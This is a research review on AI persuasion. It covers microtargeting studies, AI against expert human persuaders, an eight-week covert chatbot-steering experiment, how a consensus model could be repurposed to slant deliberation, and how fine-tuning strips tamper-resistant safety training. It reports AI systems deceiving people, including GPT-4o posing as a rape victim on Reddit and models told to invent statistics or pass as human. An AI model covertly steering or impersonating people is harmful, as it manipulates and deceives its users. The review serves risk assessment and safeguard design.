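The size of $G$ depends on how differently people respond. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) summarises earlier research as showing that political advertisements have small and uniform effects. If so, much the same advertisement is best for everyone and $G$ is close to zero. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) describes an exception, a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no effect on average but mobilised some groups differently from others.

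Finding the best single message takes some work. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that campaign staff tend to mistake what works on them for what works on less political voters. Campaigns can avoid this mistake by testing their messages. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments in which US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Because testing can identify a strong generic message, an experiment that compares a tailored message with a weak generic one will make tailoring look better than it is.

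### Choosing which message a group sees

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) compared tailored messages with a tested message. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed more than 23,000 Americans either one video advertisement about a policy or just basic information about it. Some advertisements supported an immigration bill, the US Citizenship Act of 2021, and others concerned a universal basic income. The researchers then trained a machine-learning model on the results to predict which advertisement would work best on whom.

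In the second phase, more than 5,000 new participants saw the advertisement that had done best overall, one picked at random, or one the machine-learning model had picked for them. A control group again saw only basic information. Choosing advertisements by a single trait of the participant, such as party, was about 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement, and using up to four traits added nothing to this.

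The 70% is a relative gain, so if the best single advertisement moved people by two points, choosing advertisements by trait would move them by 3.4. The advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Still, the result is good evidence that targeting can beat a strong single message when a campaign has measured how different groups respond.

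Adding more traits probably didn't help because each one divides the same data into smaller groups, which makes the predictions less reliable. Better data would solve this, but political campaigns rarely get it. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that campaigns seldom learn whether someone changed their mind, unlike online shops, which learn whether someone bought the product. Anyone who wants to train a reward model to predict belief change faces the same shortage of data.

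The reward model of a converted consensus model could choose texts in much the same way, but based on the reader's own words instead of their party affiliation.

### Writing a message from personal traits

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested 200-word messages that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for participants while they were taking a survey. The study was run in July 2023, early in the subject's history, but its design remains one of the clearest. The researchers collected ten facts about each of 8,587 Americans, including age, religion, occupation and party. Each person then saw one of three kinds of message or no message. The first kind used between one and nine true facts about the reader. The second used false facts, as if GPT-4 were writing for somebody else. GPT-4 wrote the third kind without any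 information about the reader, aiming only to be as persuasive as possible.

The table gives the effects in percentage points compared with no message. The average gives more weight to the more precise results.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Not tailored | Tailored to false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
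| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They did clearly worse on China and NATO. Each additional fact about a person added 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and no fact was more useful than the others. People aged 46 or over responded more to tailored messages than younger people did.

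Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for a policy may be the same for everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have predicted poorly what people with particular traits believe, or its messages may have stereotyped them in ways that readers found off-putting. Better models might predict beliefs more accurately and avoid stereotypes, but they can't make tailoring help much if the same arguments work best for everyone.

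The experiment also couldn't have detected a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from tailored messages doing roughly 3.6 points worse than untailored ones to doing 0.8 points better. The psychologists Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as conclusive, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. Hackenburg and Margetts had expected other experiments to find some advantage from tailoring.

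### Personality and the cost of a mismatch

Some experiments had already found that tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matched AI-written messages to people's personality or politics. In one study, people rated messages that fitted their political ideology as more persuasive and were willing to give more to the politicians who used them. Someone who was one standard deviation more liberal would give about $2 more, out of $100, to a politician with a liberal message than to one with a conservative message.

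In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon and colleagues likewise found across four studies that people rated political advertisements as slightly more persuasive when they fitted the reader's personality. In their simulation of 100,000 readers, switching from advertisements with a typical degree of mismatch to perfectly matched ones pushed about 2,500 more readers past the midpoint of the rating scale. They call these readers "persuaded", although a reader can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their mind. The advantage doesn't seem to depend on secrecy, since some of it remained when Carrella, Simchon and colleagues added pop-up warnings to such advertisements in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025).

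These comparisons are between messages that fit the reader and messages that fit less well or not at all. Hackenburg and Margetts also found that messages tailored to true facts about the reader scored 1.7 points higher on average than messages tailored to false ones. That difference could be due to chance, and the untailored message scored higher than both. Part of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore be the harm done by a mismatch, which a sponsor can avoid by not tailoring at all.

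A more recent experiment, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), included all three kinds of message and measured actual donations. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities. Some posts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a very different person, and some were generic. Each participant saw six posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it.

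In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts did not raise more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a statistically reliable difference of about a quarter of a cent per post. Caffier and colleagues used the same AI-written posts in both studies and changed only the human writers, who in the second study wrote for people like themselves, so better AI tailoring can't explain the different results. Readers rated the AI's generic and tailored posts equally persuasive (4.94 and 4.93 on a 7-point scale) and rated posts for the wrong reader lower (4.55).

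A sponsor with unreliable data might well do better with a generic message. Unreliable data is less of a problem for a consensus model, because people have told it their opinions directly. But a person's opinion on one issue is a poor guide to their other values.

### Personal data in a conversation

The most frequently cited evidence for tailoring comes from debates. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), 820 Americans debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Topics and sides were assigned at random. In some debates, one opponent knew the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

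When GPT-4 had its opponents' personal data, their odds of ending up in closer agreement with it were 81.7% higher than with a human opponent. If the chance were 50% with a human, it would be about 65% with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4's odds advantage was 21.3%, which was not statistically significant. Human debaters didn't benefit reliably from the same data.

The 81.7% figure compares a tailored AI with an untailored human, so it combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating a machine. For a sponsor who already has a language model, the useful comparison is between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Dividing the two estimates gives about 50% higher odds with the data. That would be a sizeable benefit, but the estimate is based on only about 150 debates of each kind, and the range for the 81.7% figure alone is 26% to 161%. Participants also did not choose their side,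 so many may have had no strong view to defend.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes another experiment, in which Timm and colleagues told AI debaters to invent plausible statistics. In personalised debates, these AIs shifted people's views more than ordinary human arguments did. The comparison is again with humans, so the invented statistics or the AIs' fluency, rather than the tailoring, could explain the result. Caffier and colleagues list the same work among studies that found no benefit from personalisation.

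Even without personal data, a model can adapt to a person's replies during a conversation. An experiment that adds personal data to a conversation therefore measures how much advance knowledge adds to what the person reveals anyway. Measuring the effect of adaptation itself requires comparing a conversation with a fixed text, and the results of such comparisons conflict. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were clearly more persuasive than a static message, but they also contained much more text, so adaptation may account for only part of the difference.

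Some researchers have also given chatbots data on people's physical reactions. For *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. A chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions the participants had chosen, and in half of the conversations it received these measurements. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it had the measurements. Across all the conversations, their views moved 0.57 points further toward its position when it had them, also on a 7-point scale.

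An effect of that size would be larger than almost anything else tailoring has achieved, so it needs a bigger test. The 95% range for the movement starts at 0.06 points, barely above zero. Unlike the other version, the chatbot that received the measurements was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. That chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, so one told to be more assertive might have done just as well without sensors.

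### When the persuader knows the person's opinion

The best measurement of tailoring in conversation comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three methods. The simplest gave the model instructions that included the participant's initial rating of the political position, from 0 to 100, and their written reasons for it. Another used supervised fine-tuning on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine more items, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. The third gave all of this information to the reward model that chose among candidate replies.

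Averaged over all methods and studies, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with a 95% range from 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any study. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation contributed less than a twentieth of that. The prompt asking for facts and evidence added about five times as much as personalisation.

This result also helps reconcile the earlier ones. The experiment's margin of error was about a tenth of that in Hackenburg and Margetts's study of static messages, partly because the experiment had far more participants and recorded their views beforehand. The earlier study would usually have missed a true benefit of half a point. The small debates and laboratory studies couldn't have detected a benefit that small either, so any benefit they reported had to be large, whether it was real or due to chance.

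The method that gave the model a person's rating and reasons is the closest available test of what a consensus model could do, since such a model also receives people's opinions in their own words. Knowing someone's exact reasons in advance did little to make the model more persuasive, probably because people explain their views once the conversation starts. The tailored models were also compared against a strong baseline, since the untailored models were already good at producing facts that persuaded many different people.

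The reward model was also limited because it could only use information about a person if one of the candidate replies happened to suit them. Putting that information in a model's instructions avoids this limit, since the model can write for the person directly, but this didn't produce a large benefit either.

### Approval and belief change

Knowing people's opinions helped the 2022 consensus model much more, but the gain was in approval of its statements. When Bakker and colleagues left some group members' opinions out of the model's input, those members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others on a 7-point scale (95% range 0.21 to 0.73), though they rated its quality about the same.

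The 0.47 on the 7-point scale is equivalent to about eight points on a scale from 0 to 100. Personalisation added less than half a point to belief change on a scale of that length. This comparison is rough because the two experiments asked different people different questions. The members left out also saw a statement the model had written for other people rather than a generic one, so the eight points may include some harm from the mismatch. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two outcomes behave differently.

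A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a text argues for a position at distance $d$ from the reader's own, and the share of readers who accept it falls steadily from everyone at $d=0$ to nobody at $d=D$. Those who accept it move a fraction $k$ of the way toward it. Then

$$\text{approval}=1-\frac{d}{D},\qquad \text{average movement}=k\,d\left(1-\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

With $D=40$ points and $k=\tfrac12$, 90% of readers approve of a text 4 points from their view, but it moves readers by an average of only 1.8 points. If the text is 20 points away, only half approve, but the average movement is 5 points. Approval is highest at $d=0$, where the text changes nothing. A model that knows exactly what its readers think can easily write such a text, which is why that knowledge is useful for finding consensus. Real readers are less predictable than this, and a good argument may persuade them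 from further away.

Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, also point out that people often like a persuasive message, but making them like it more doesn't necessarily change their attitudes. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) review the early research on tailoring in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* They report that people viewed AI messages as more persuasive when the messages fitted their personality. But none of the three studies that measured people's attitudes found a significant difference between targeted and untargeted messages.

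The relationship between how people rate a message and how much it persuades them varies across studies. In the second donation study, tailoring raised giving slightly even though readers rated the AI's tailored and generic posts the same. In the headset experiment, both ratings and views moved in the chatbot's favour. Still, a sponsor who judged a converted consensus model by how much its targets liked its messages would probably overestimate how much it was changing their minds.

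### Where tailoring might add more

Hackenburg and colleagues measured personalisation only in conversations, where the person's view eventually comes out anyway. A consensus model writes a fixed text and gets no reply, so it can only anticipate the reader's objections from the opinion it receives beforehand. Having that opinion in advance could therefore help more than it does in conversation. Hackenburg and Margetts did test fixed texts, but they tailored them to demographic facts instead of opinions. No known experiment has given a model someone's written opinion, had it write a single persuasive message for that person, and compared the result with the best untailored message. This is the most important gap in the evidence for estimating what a converted consensus model could do.

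The effect of tailoring could also change over repeated conversations. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, note that a language model can ask people questions, store the answers and use them in later conversations. Most of the experiments on tailoring gave the model a few facts or a paragraph of text and a single chance to use them. It is unclear whether a model that remembered what had failed would gradually become more persuasive than one that started afresh each time.

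Tailoring may matter more for honesty than for persuasive power. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to hide that it was tailoring its messages and to try to pass for a human, because real operations are often covert. When readers each receive a different text, they can't easily compare what they were told. A persuader could make only true statements but tell drivers only about the road repairs and bus passengers only about the buses.

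The Habermas Machine collects people's opinions and their rankings and criticisms of statements, which make a richer profile than any of these experiments used. Rankings and criticisms show how someone responded to particular wording, so they are more direct evidence than demographic facts of how that person might respond to an argument. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a profile helps a model change people's minds. If it does, a sponsor could gather it by running an apparently neutral consensus session before sending any persuasive messages.

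## From survey experiments to influence in the world

Language models now persuade better than skilled humans in written conversations that researchers pay people to have. Outside an experiment, a repurposed consensus model's influence would also depend on whether people read what it writes, and most of the disagreement about that influence is over how often they would.

### AI against expert persuaders

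In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. Three of their four experiments measured opinion change on UK policy positions much as the team's 2025 experiments had, on the same scale from 0 to 100. This time people talked for about 14 minutes with either a human or an AI model, without being told which. The models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, followed the 2025 prompt asking for facts and evidence.

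The human persuaders were well prepared and motivated. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept the best 87. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour, and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

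The table shows how far each group moved people compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement could have been due to chance.

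The fourth experiment measured donations. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not predict real donations well. That seems right, although it also applies to the canvassers' result.

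Most of the effect on attitudes also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A sponsor with one chance to reach each person would therefore have much more influence by doing so just before a vote than a year earlier.

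### Speed and volume

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words a message in some conversations and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Under these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to 1.6).

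The limits also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers found no reliable difference between humans and AI. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned, but only about 7 points lower on how well they felt understood. So the AI's advantage seems to come much more from the quantity of information than from rapport.

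The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims separately. More claims might persuade people because each one adds a little, because a longer list is more likely to include one that suits the listener, or because people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The number of accurate claims in a conversation predicted persuasiveness less well than the number of all claims. Participants hardly noticed the inaccurate ones, whose share of the conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. The Habermas Machine relies on its participants to object to bad statements, and these results suggest that they would miss many factual errors.

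A consensus model that still wrote one short statement for people to read at their own pace would have little of the AI's advantage in speed and volume.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting much closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other usual features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the experiment. The researchers paid them for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subjects they liked.

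The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The researchers chose it because few people hold firm views on it and because it can come up naturally in talk about jobs, money or automation. They assigned participants at random to three arms:

- In the covert arm, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation, whenever there was a natural opening.
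- In the control arm, people used the same chatbot without the instruction, then had a conversation about autumn in the final survey.
- In the single-conversation arm, people also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, but the final survey included an openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Comparing the covert arm with the other two before the final conversation isolates the effect of the hidden instruction in everyday use, including the times when it did not apply. Comparing the single-conversation arm with the control arm after the final conversation gives the effect that a typical survey experiment measures, in the same population and on the same issue.

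Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a ballot proposal for $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point figure is indistinguishable from zero (its 95% range is −1.6 to 3.7), though the effect on the full three-question scale was just about statistically significant.

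In a separate test before the launch, both models used on the service (DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5) shifted people's views a long way in open conversations about basic income, so they were capable enough. But the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations in the covert arm. After five weeks, just a third of participants had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

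Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Let $r$ be the increase in the share of people who received the chatbot's argument because of the hidden instruction, and $e$ the effect on someone who received it. The average effect is then

$$E=r\,e$$

With $E=0.034$ and $r=0.51$, the covert argument's effect on the people it reached, $e$, is about 0.07 standard deviations. Limited exposure therefore halved the average effect, but the open conversation's effect was still about five times as large as $e$. The covert argument was weak because it was made only in passing, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

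Timing also favours the open conversation, because people rated their views immediately after it, while someone in the covert arm might have read the chatbot's argument weeks before the survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14. This group may differ from the rest in other ways, but the figure suggests that some of the covert effect had faded by the time of the survey. The researchers had planned a later survey to measure how long both effects lasted, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small.

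Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that is more relevant to a consensus model. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

| Kind of persuasion | Effect, in standard deviations |
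|---|---|
| Covert, everyone assigned to it over eight weeks | 0.034 |
| Covert, people who received the argument | 0.068 |
| Covert, people paid to discuss the topic (social media) | 0.168 |
| Open, one conversation | 0.36 |

The third row covers a different topic and uses different questions, so it isn't strictly comparable. Still, hidden steering appears to work much better when people are already discussing the subject.

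Some users noticed the steering. People in the covert arm rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though trust in the service and actual use of it were about the same in the two groups. A company that steered users harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

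### Campaign texts and influence operations

Several campaigns used AI to text voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. One user, the West Virginia Democratic candidate Ace Parsi, told CBS News of being "personally pretty against AI". The article describes persuasion through instructions and does not mention retraining.

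The market grew quickly. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* reports that the vendor Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and roughly 50 so far in 2026. A partner at another vendor, Vector Political, told the station that 5 to 10% of people reply and that some talk to the chatbot for hours, though vendors have an interest in reporting high figures. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign where only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, of whom 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Campaigns and Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters now ignore campaign texts. These figures don't measure whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

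Foreign influence operations have used language models too, apparently with little success. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

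That first report is old by the standards of the field, and OpenAI can only detect operations that use its own services. A sponsor who ran a retrained open-weight model on private computers would not appear in such reports, so the reports provide no evidence about how common or effective such operations are.

### Why visible effects are scarce

Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and they aren't. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Yet the Republicans lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", with participants who volunteered their attention, hold weak views and trust the AI by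 default.

The advertisements are weak evidence for this. An AI-generated video is still an advertisement, and its failure reveals little about what a conversation can do. (The models tested in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* outperformed standard campaign advertisements.)

A rough calculation shows that the polls are no better as evidence. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% reply. If all 17,000 had a full persuasive conversation, and the vote among them shifted by 21 points as in the basic income experiment, the campaign would gain about 3,600 votes, or less than 0.4% of the voters it texted. A gain that small would be undetectable in polls with a four-point error. The calculation supports Tadepalli's view that the total effect is small, but not the inference that the conversations themselves didn't work.

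The best-documented limit on AI persuasion is the difficulty of getting people's attention. Yale researchers ran Facebook advertisements offering people a dollar to discuss politics with an AI. The advertisements reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the hard part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) still estimates that persuading one voter costs less with AI, at $48 to $74 including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. It concludes that the threat is small for now because this kind of exposure is hard to scale up, but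 will grow as more people use chatbots.

Distrust of AI in general may not offer much protection against persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to a language model that argued against their opinion, but some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. Being suspicious of a particular agenda might help more, since DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning about political bias made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

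Competing messages probably matter too. A survey experiment presents one side of an issue, while voters in an election hear from both sides for months. Many voters have also already made up their minds. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots, much of the effect would cancel out. Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to do even worse on a polarised issue than it did on basic income. According to Huxiu, the sociologist Robb Willer told *Science* that people's persuadability may already be near its limit after thousands of years of practice at persuasion.

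Experiments may also understate what AI can do. Linch notes that researchers can't ethically let a model lie freely or impersonate people, whereas a dishonest operator can do both. A team from Zurich nevertheless had GPT-4o secretly pose as real people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The team's accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In OpenAI's own test, contractors had rated arguments that the same model wrote for such discussions at about the 78th percentile. But the lying may not explain the gap, because OpenAI's test measured ratings of the arguments, not changed minds.

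Linch nevertheless rates AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional, giving more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, shaping mass opinion and inventing ideologies, which the experiments don't measure, so the rating conflicts with their results less than it seems to. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best human persuaders soon. If so, the lack of large effects today would be a poor guide to the next few years.

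Attention looks like the most important limit on total influence, since it constrained campaign texts, the Facebook advertisements and the eight-week experiment. But even the people the covert chatbot reached barely changed their views. A sponsor who got people's attention would still have to deliver a substantial message without revealing the attempt to persuade them.

### On a deliberation platform

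No experiment has tested covert persuasion on a deliberation platform, so what follows is inference.

A consensus system already has its participants' attention. They have chosen to discuss a political question, and they read the system's statements closely enough to rank and criticise them. Almost all of them would receive a slanted message, compared with 60% in the covert arm of the basic income experiment. Users of the Reddit forum had similarly invited argument, which may be one reason the Zurich accounts did well there.

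Hidden steering could still be weak. A sponsor couldn't argue openly without destroying the appearance of neutrality, so the covert results are a better guide than the 21 points from an open conversation. Assuming that opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 30, the effect was about 2 points among people who received the covert argument about basic income and about 5 points in the social media test. That range seems a reasonable guess for a slanted consensus session, but the effect could easily be smaller because a statement too far from the group's opinions will lose the vote. The Habermas Machine was not instructed to steer its groups, and it did not reliably do so.

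The effect could also be larger in real use than in survey experiments. A session presents several statements on the same question, and participants may take the winner as evidence of what their neighbours think. They may also argue less with a machine than with a human mediator. These effects could add up over repeated sessions, though the eight-week experiment showed no sign of covert effects building over time.

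Few people take part in such sessions, so a sponsor would reach far fewer people than with a popular chatbot. But a citizens' assembly usually reports to someone, and a slanted statement could influence policy without changing any participant's mind if officials took it for the public's agreed view. A study that measured only belief change would miss this influence on policy.

A direct test would randomly assign groups to one of four versions of the same session. The first would use the ordinary consensus system. The second and third would use the same system with a hidden instruction to lean toward a position chosen in advance, or against it. In the fourth, people would see the group's opinions and then an openly persuasive message, to show how much their views could be changed at all. Everyone would privately rate their support for the position before the session, just after it, and some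 weeks later.

Let $\bar b_{+}$ be the average final support for the position in groups whose system leaned toward it, and $\bar b_{-}$ the average where it leaned away. The steering effect is

$$S=\frac{\bar b_{+}-\bar b_{-}}{2}$$

Groups also converge in ordinary sessions, but this happens in both versions, so it should cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The ordinary version would show whether steering toward the position works as well as steering away from it.

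The test would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, each leaning version needs about $15.7/(2S)^2$ people, with $S$ in standard deviations. That is about 140 people if steering works as well as it did in the social media test, but about 3,400 if it works only as well as eight weeks of covert mentions. These numbers rise because group members influence one another, and fall if the analysis adjusts for people's initial views. Running each version with and without the votes and the round of criticism would also help show whether participants can notice a slant and remove it.

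## Safeguards against repurposing a consensus model

Whether a safeguard works depends on who wants to repurpose the model. An operator runs the consensus system and can change any part of it. An outside customer can only send requests or training data to a company that keeps the model on its own computers. Someone with a copy of the model's weights (its parameters) can retrain it in private. A measure that stops the customer may not stop the other two.

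### What a developer can withhold

DeepMind has never released Chinchilla, the language model behind both of its consensus systems, so outsiders can't download the original writer or reward model. But the Habermas Machine's public repository contains the questions and participants' data, as Tessler and colleagues mention in their 2026 essay. The writer's training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. According to *habermas machine*, the writer went through three rounds of fine-tuning, each on roughly 5,000 statements that people had rated highly. This is little training, so someone with a good open-weight model could probably build a similar writer.

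Withholding a consensus model does little to limit AI persuasion in general, because a sponsor can build a persuasive model without it. An 8-billion-parameter open-weight model has matched a far larger commercial model at persuasion without any consensus training. Withholding the consensus model might still hinder a sponsor who wanted to imitate a trusted system closely enough to fool its users.

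Withholding the reward model does little to prevent repurposing, because it predicts agreement rather than belief change. A developer who has a predictor of belief change, or the expensive data needed to train one, has good reason to keep it private, whether or not they release the model that writes the statements.

Participants' data also need protection for the participants' sake. A paragraph about someone's views on asylum or prisons can identify its author even without a name, and it would help anyone who wanted to target that person later. A platform can store opinions separately from identities and delete them after the session. This protects people from data thieves and the platform's future owners, but not from an operator who keeps a copy.

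### Training that is meant to survive tampering

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so researchers have looked for training methods that make a model's refusals survive retraining. A review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that papers on these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the parameters. In tests by other teams, however, the best methods lasted several hundred steps.

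Hossain and colleagues then tested nine tampering methods on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated damage from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. Every model's damage score was above 0.74 under the method that worked best against it.

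Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. One defence, CRL, gave some protection against harmless fine-tuning, after which the model scored 0.26 instead of 0.35. It gave none against deliberate attacks, after which the model scored 0.85 with or without it. Another defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model was much less capable even before any attack. It scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model, partly because it no longer gave answers in the required format.

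The team also applied seven defences to three models, and none resisted all the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. The results were better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the damage score from 0.56 to 0.07 in one Qwen model, but only to 0.41 in a Llama model. Such defences may therefore help against carelessness or a half-hearted attempt. Larger models don't seem to be more resistant. In a preliminary test, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 0.93 after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version.

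A newer method had a similar weakness. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes safety training guided by probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The training withstood an attack that suppresses refusals inside the model, but fine-tuning on 400 conversations undid it, even when all of them were harmless.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had more success by intervening earlier. They removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data, so the models never learned the material, and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded 8 to 9% of the documents without any visible loss of other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about the missing subject, more than ten times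 as many as earlier methods had withstood. However, they could still use the information when it was supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

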